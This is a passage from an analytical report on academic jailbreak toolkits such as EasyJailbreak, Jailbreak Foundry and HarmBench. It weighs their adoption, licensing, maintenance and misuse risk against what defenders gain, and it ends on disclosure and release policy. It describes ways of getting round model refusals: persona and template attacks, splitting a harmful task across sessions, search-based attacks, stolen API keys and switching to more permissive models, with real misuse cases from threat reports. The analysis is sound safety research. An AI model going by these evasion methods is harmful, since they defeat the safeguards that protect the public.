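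| JailbreakBench | Academic researchers | MIT | Last recorded change April 2025 |
| EasyJailbreak | Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | GPL-3.0 | Last recorded change March 2025 |

NVIDIA has promised to keep contributing to garak in the long term. Of the 75 people who had contributed code to PyRIT by late summer 2025, only four used academic email addresses. Researchers have less reason to maintain old code. As Chu and colleagues argue, academic careers reward new papers, funding is short-term, and the libraries that benchmarks depend on change constantly.

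Maintenance matters more for an attack toolkit than for a request file, which still works without updates. The slides by Fang and colleagues describe a coverage gap that grows after every release, as new attacks appear but the toolkit's collection stays fixed. In August 2025, the examples in EasyJailbreak's README still used older models: Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4. By contrast, garak had 23 kinds of model connection by February 2026, so a company was more likely to find one that suited its system.

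The licence probably matters most to companies that sell software. EasyJailbreak's GPL licence doesn't restrict a company that only tests its own chatbot, but a company that distributes a product containing the code generally has to release the product's source code. Apache and MIT licences don't require this. General Analysis, whose toolkit can run attacks on HarmBench's requests, offers its software under either the GPL or a paid commercial licence, according to SourcePulse's *GA by General-Analysis*. The licence can't explain the whole pattern, though, because JailbreakBench has a permissive licence and fewer stars than EasyJailbreak.

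Ease of installation is another likely factor. Chu and colleagues found that only 39% of the benchmarks they studied provided code that worked without changes, and mismatched library versions were among the most common problems. Benchmarks with runnable code gained citations significantly faster than those with no accessible code, while tidier code made no measurable difference. Citations were more strongly associated with author prominence, with a correlation of 0.71 with the leading author's h-index, a measure of publication record. These findings don't establish causation, and the study covered benchmarks, not general toolkits.

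In spring 2024, EasyJailbreak's list of required libraries, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, accepted any version of most of the libraries shown and set only a minimum version for others. A later update to one of them could therefore break an attack or change how it runs, a problem Chu and colleagues warn about. The list did require version 1.0 or later of OpenAI's library, so EasyJailbreak avoided the failures that Chu and colleagues found in benchmarks written for older versions.

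Any company with a chatbot might want to scan it with garak, but only a few researchers need to combine one attack's Selector with another's Mutator. EasyJailbreak could suit most of those researchers and still have far fewer GitHub stars than garak.

### Whether requests, judges or toolkits set the standard

HarmBench's requests have become more of a standard among researchers than EasyJailbreak's design. All four later Chinese teams borrowed requests, but only AISafetyLab kept a design similar to EasyJailbreak's. A request set is also much easier to adopt, because a researcher can load the file without changing the rest of the experiment.

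Tests that use the same HarmBench requests can measure different things. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, has tested 81 models on 400 of these requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *helm harmbench*, the leaderboard sends the requests without any attack and scores the answers with its own safety classifier. Its results measure how models respond to plain harmful requests, while HarmBench's own results measure how well they resist jailbreaks. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and readers who saw only the name "HarmBench" might not realise that the tests differ. Stanford AIMS Lab also marks the HELM version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models well. The same requests could still be useful with strong attacks added.

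A shared judge does more to make scores comparable because it fixes what counts as a success. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety page listed 13,500 downloads of HarmBench's main classifier, a count that normally covers the previous month. That is substantial use for a judge from 2024, although one automated system can account for many downloads. HarmBench's separate classifier for developing attacks had only 1,050. Many users may need only final scores, but some may be developing attacks against the same judge that scores them.

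Two companies that use a widely installed toolkit such as garak will probably test for many of the same weaknesses and keep similar records, but their scores may not be comparable if they run different versions. Researchers who publish comparisons would do better to share a set of requests and a reliable judge. They could then produce the attacks with EasyJailbreak, OpenRT or their own code.

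## Whether the toolkits made attacks easier

People can use these toolkits to test models or to misuse them. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to find or invent an attack, run it, and use the model's answer to do harm. A toolkit could make attacks much easier to run but add little harm if malicious users already have simpler methods or can't do much with the answers.

### What the developers say about misuse

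Zhou and colleagues write that one advantage of EasyJailbreak is that its design "lowers the development barrier for new attacks", since researchers can reuse existing components and write only the new ones. Running a known attack is even easier. In their PAIR example, the user only has to specify the models and the set of requests.

The EasyJailbreak paper's ethics statement acknowledges that people could misuse the software. It supports telling model developers about vulnerabilities before making them public, calls for ethical use, and promises monitoring and updates as new threats emerge. The updates seem to have stopped in early 2025. The statement doesn't name any developers that the group notified. Anyone can install the software, and the group's website lets visitors compare the answers that different attacks produced.

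Fang and colleagues are more direct about the risks of Jailbreak Foundry, acknowledging that reducing the engineering work "may lower the barrier for misuse" by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They respond with a single sentence in favour of responsible deployment and release. Their impact statement mentions no access controls, delayed release or notice to model developers, and the code is public. Both groups therefore seem to rely mainly on their users' good intentions.

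### The case that attacks became easier to run

Without a toolkit, someone who wanted to try a dozen attacks had to install the code for each one separately, or write it if none was public, and then connect it to the target model. With EasyJailbreak's shared interface, a malicious user can try them in turn and needs only one to work. In Jailbreak Foundry's test of 30 attacks on the same ten models, 20 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests to six or more models. Several of those models were already old, but someone who chose attacks without understanding them would still have had a good chance of success.

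Jailbreak Foundry also shortens the time between an attack's publication and its arrival in a toolkit. Fang and colleagues complain that manual work delays this by weeks or months, while their agents need about half an hour. The delay is bad for researchers who want up-to-date tests, but it gives model developers time to respond. Faster arrival makes little difference for a simple template, because anyone can copy the text from the paper on the day it appears. It matters more for attacks that need a search loop or a long conversation, which are tedious to carry out by hand.

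These toolkits still require more skill than pasting a prompt into a chat window. A user has to install Python software, connect it to a model and fix whatever breaks, which is a real obstacle with a toolkit as old as EasyJailbreak.

### Attacks were already public

Online communities were sharing jailbreaks before these toolkits existed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research that identified 131 such communities on platforms including Reddit and Discord. Their members used personas, fictional settings and claims that the rules did not apply, much like the human-written attacks in EasyJailbreak.

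Hackers have used public jailbreak prompts. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed groups had misused its Gemini chatbot. Bitdefender's *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes* quotes Google's finding that some of them pasted in public prompts and made small changes to the final instruction. One group tried several public jailbreak prompts to get harmful Python code (Fortune, 2025). These attempts failed, and according to TechTarget, Google saw no original or persistent prompt attacks from the groups it tracked.

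A larger study suggests that most people use fairly simple prompts. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations from chat websites and hacking events, and analysed about 104,000 of them. They compared successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary and predictability. To measure the differences, they used Cliff's delta:

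$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the values for random messages from two different groups. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to have higher values, and the researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Of their 36 comparisons, 33 were in that range. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. Ignoring ties, the jailbreak message would be longer in about 60% of random pairs.

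The study is weaker evidence about toolkits than its size suggests. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This test would count an exchange of insults but could miss a calm request for dangerous instructions or a request in code. Someone running EasyJailbreak would also usually connect to a model directly, so their prompts wouldn't appear in data from a chat website.

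Creo and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from their results. They think ordinary users may have reached a limit on how complex a jailbreak they can invent, and that researchers could break this limit by publishing more sophisticated attacks for others to copy. A toolkit would be an obvious way to spread such attacks. The study has no direct evidence that this has happened, but the possibility means that the existence of public prompts doesn't settle whether toolkits made attacks easier.

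### Costs, bans and weaker old attacks

Published attacks also become less effective as developers improve their models. In Jailbreak Foundry's common test on GPT-5.1, DeepInception and TAP failed completely, while the newer JAIL-CON nearly always worked. Model improvements therefore make an old collection like EasyJailbreak's less useful to attackers, but they protect less against a toolkit that keeps adding attacks from new papers.

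Attacks that search for a prompt can need hundreds of queries or days of computing time. That ought to discourage casual users, but needing many queries is not enough to stop a determined attacker. Criminals don't always pay for their queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that tried to use a public script to open premium accounts automatically and cancel them immediately. Another group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities.

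A long search also gives the provider more chances to notice it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But after Anthropic removed the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, the operator returned within days. An attacker can also search for a prompt on an open model on their own computer and send only the finished version to the commercial model. The provider then has far less to detect, although prompts found this way often work less well on another model.

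### Open models as an alternative

People have altered or trained some open models to rarely refuse requests, so a malicious user may not need a jailbreak. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of these uncensored models, researchers searched three underground forums for the models' names and checked the results by hand. They found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 uncensored models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications built on such models, including tools for writing malicious code. In the others, skilled users explained how to build similar applications on a private computer.

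Thirty-two listings is a small number, and many attackers evidently still prefer commercial models. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for hacking. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones.

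The importance of a jailbreak toolkit depends on how good these alternatives are. Let $a$ be the chance that an attacker gets the help they want through a jailbreak, and $o$ the chance that they can get it another way, such as from an open model. If the two are independent, the chance of getting help is

$$P(\text{help})=1-(1-a)(1-o)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a toolkit doubles $a$ from 30% to 60%. For a routine phishing email, $o$ might be 80%, and the attacker's overall chance of success would rise only from 86% to 92%. For a difficult task that only the best commercial models can do, $o$ might be 10%, and the overall chance would rise from 37% to 64%. Toolkits are therefore most worrying for the hardest and most dangerous tasks, provided that their attacks work on the best models.

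### What malicious users do in practice

The threat reports from 2026 describe many ways of avoiding refusals and bans, most of them simpler than the attacks in these toolkits. The table also lists some of the public software the users ran. Hexstrike, Strix and PentAGI are tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses.

| Report | Ways around refusals or bans | Public software |
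|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | False security-research scenarios; commercial models resold under another name | Hexstrike |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May | Expert personas; pooled accounts; automatic account creation | Hexstrike, Strix, account-pooling software |
| Anthropic, September | Split tasks; hidden purposes; stolen keys; weaker or more permissive models | PentAGI |

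Splitting a harmful task into parts can work better than disguising it. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing surveillance software. Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the user divided the work into small web-development jobs and spread them over several sessions. Toolkits such as EasyJailbreak offer little help with this, because they mostly try to get an answer to one complete harmful request. For the same reason, a model could do well in their tests and still help with a harmful project one piece at a time.

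Some malicious prompts need no disguise. Google found malware called HONESTCUE that prompts Gemini to write a short program for downloading and running a file. HONESTCUE uses this program to install more malware, but the request looks harmless without that context.

Other users switch models. The operator of the platform Anthropic banned added a feature that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. In a separate case, a scientist studying bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models because filters on the stronger ones blocked the research. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites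 and social media accounts.

Google's two 2026 reports and these Anthropic cases do not name EasyJailbreak, Jailbreak Foundry or any other academic jailbreak toolkit. There seems to be no documented case of a criminal or government-backed group using one. The omission is more significant because the same reports name other public software, so hackers evidently download open-source tools when they find them useful.

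However, toolkits send ordinary prompts, so a provider might recognise a well-known template without being able to tell which software sent it. Providers also wouldn't see attacks on an open model running on someone's own computer. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its selection as notable rather than typical.

Work with expert testers is consistent with the threat reports. The jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of which came from experienced testers, needed no search software. These testers are far more skilled than most malicious users, but their results suggest that even strong attackers can succeed without a toolkit.

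The most likely reason for the lack of documented cases is that malicious users have had little need for these toolkits. That need could grow if developers get better at detecting split tasks and false personas. The bird flu case shows that filters can already push a user towards weaker models. Such a user would gain much more from a jailbreak that worked on stronger models than from another way to get a phishing email.

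### From an answer to real harm

Even a successful jailbreak may not help someone who lacks the skill to use the answer. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that, at least until the end of 2025, AI mostly helped people who were already skilled, who used it for routine programming such as checking for errors. It also found that low-skilled criminals got less use from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. A jailbreak toolkit wouldn't make up for a lack of skill, since it gets answers from a model but doesn't carry out the crime.

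Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 are more worrying. The hacktivist with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them, using AI agents for much of the work. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The two accounts differ partly because they cover different periods and because Anthropic chose unusually serious cases. But AI agents have also become much better at long tasks, so the earlier finding about low-skilled criminals may already be out of date.

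AI agents can't remove every obstacle, particularly for physical weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop rocket guidance software and got around some of its refusals by hiding the purpose of the work. The group's test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

More capable AI agents seem to have done more than jailbreak toolkits to help people use a model's output to cause harm. They also make each successful jailbreak more dangerous, because a model that can break into a network by itself helps an attacker much more than one that only explains how.

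### What defenders have gained

The best-documented benefit to defenders is in research. HarmBench, for example, used GCG to train a model that resisted the attack much better. Two other groups used OpenRT's attacks to test new ways of making models safer. Without shared code, the researchers would have had to rebuild the attacks or test their defences against fewer of them.

A toolkit can also reveal a weakness that an average would hide, such as GPT-OSS-120B's vulnerability to Mousetrap. For this reason, Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences with a small but varied set of attacks. A developer could use the successful prompts to train the model or a filter, though this may protect less well against very different attacks.

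There is less evidence that the toolkits have improved commercial products. Google and Anthropic both describe changing their safeguards after investigating real misuse. Google strengthened Gemini and the classifiers that screen its use. Anthropic launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives after people had used Claude for weapons work. There seems to be no comparable public record of a company fixing a model because of EasyJailbreak's results.

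Companies don't publish all of their tests, so some may have used these toolkits privately. Criminals may have done so too, but the evidence for defensive use is somewhat better because researchers have documented their use of OpenRT. There is no clear public record of EasyJailbreak leading to serious misuse or to a major improvement in defences.

### Release choices

Many early jailbreak researchers withheld their prompts to prevent misuse. EasyJailbreak, however, published its raw outputs, and JailbreakBench published the prompts submitted to it, so that others could check the results.

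Withholding only the code now offers little protection. Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt eight attacks that had no usable public code, and its versions succeeded on an average of 86% of requests, compared with 90% in the original papers. Withholding the exact prompts would probably protect more, because Jailbreak Foundry copies prompt templates word for word from papers when it can. Researchers could still share those prompts privately with people who need to check the results.

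Telling developers about a problem before publishing it works well for many software bugs. When Google discovered that criminals planned to exploit a flaw in a popular administration tool, it worked with the company behind the tool to disrupt the attack. Jailbreaks are harder to fix. A developer can quickly block a known template, but someone may be able to reword it, and people who have already downloaded an open model can keep using the old version.

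EasyJailbreak and Jailbreak Foundry mostly collect attacks that other researchers have already published, so a warning from their makers just before release would come late. Now that software can turn a paper into working code in half an hour, researchers who invent an attack should warn model developers before publishing it.

When Anthropic published its biology cases, it described how people had tried to avoid its safeguards but did not name the institutions, countries or specific techniques. Jailbreak researchers could similarly publish an attack's general method and success rates, and give the working prompts only to developers and trusted researchers until the attack is mostly ineffective.

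Delaying a toolkit's version of an attack achieves little if the attack already has public code. For example, JAIL-CON had usable public code before Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt it. Fang and colleagues' decision to release Jailbreak Foundry mattered more for the eight attacks without usable public code, because the release may have given the public their first working versions.
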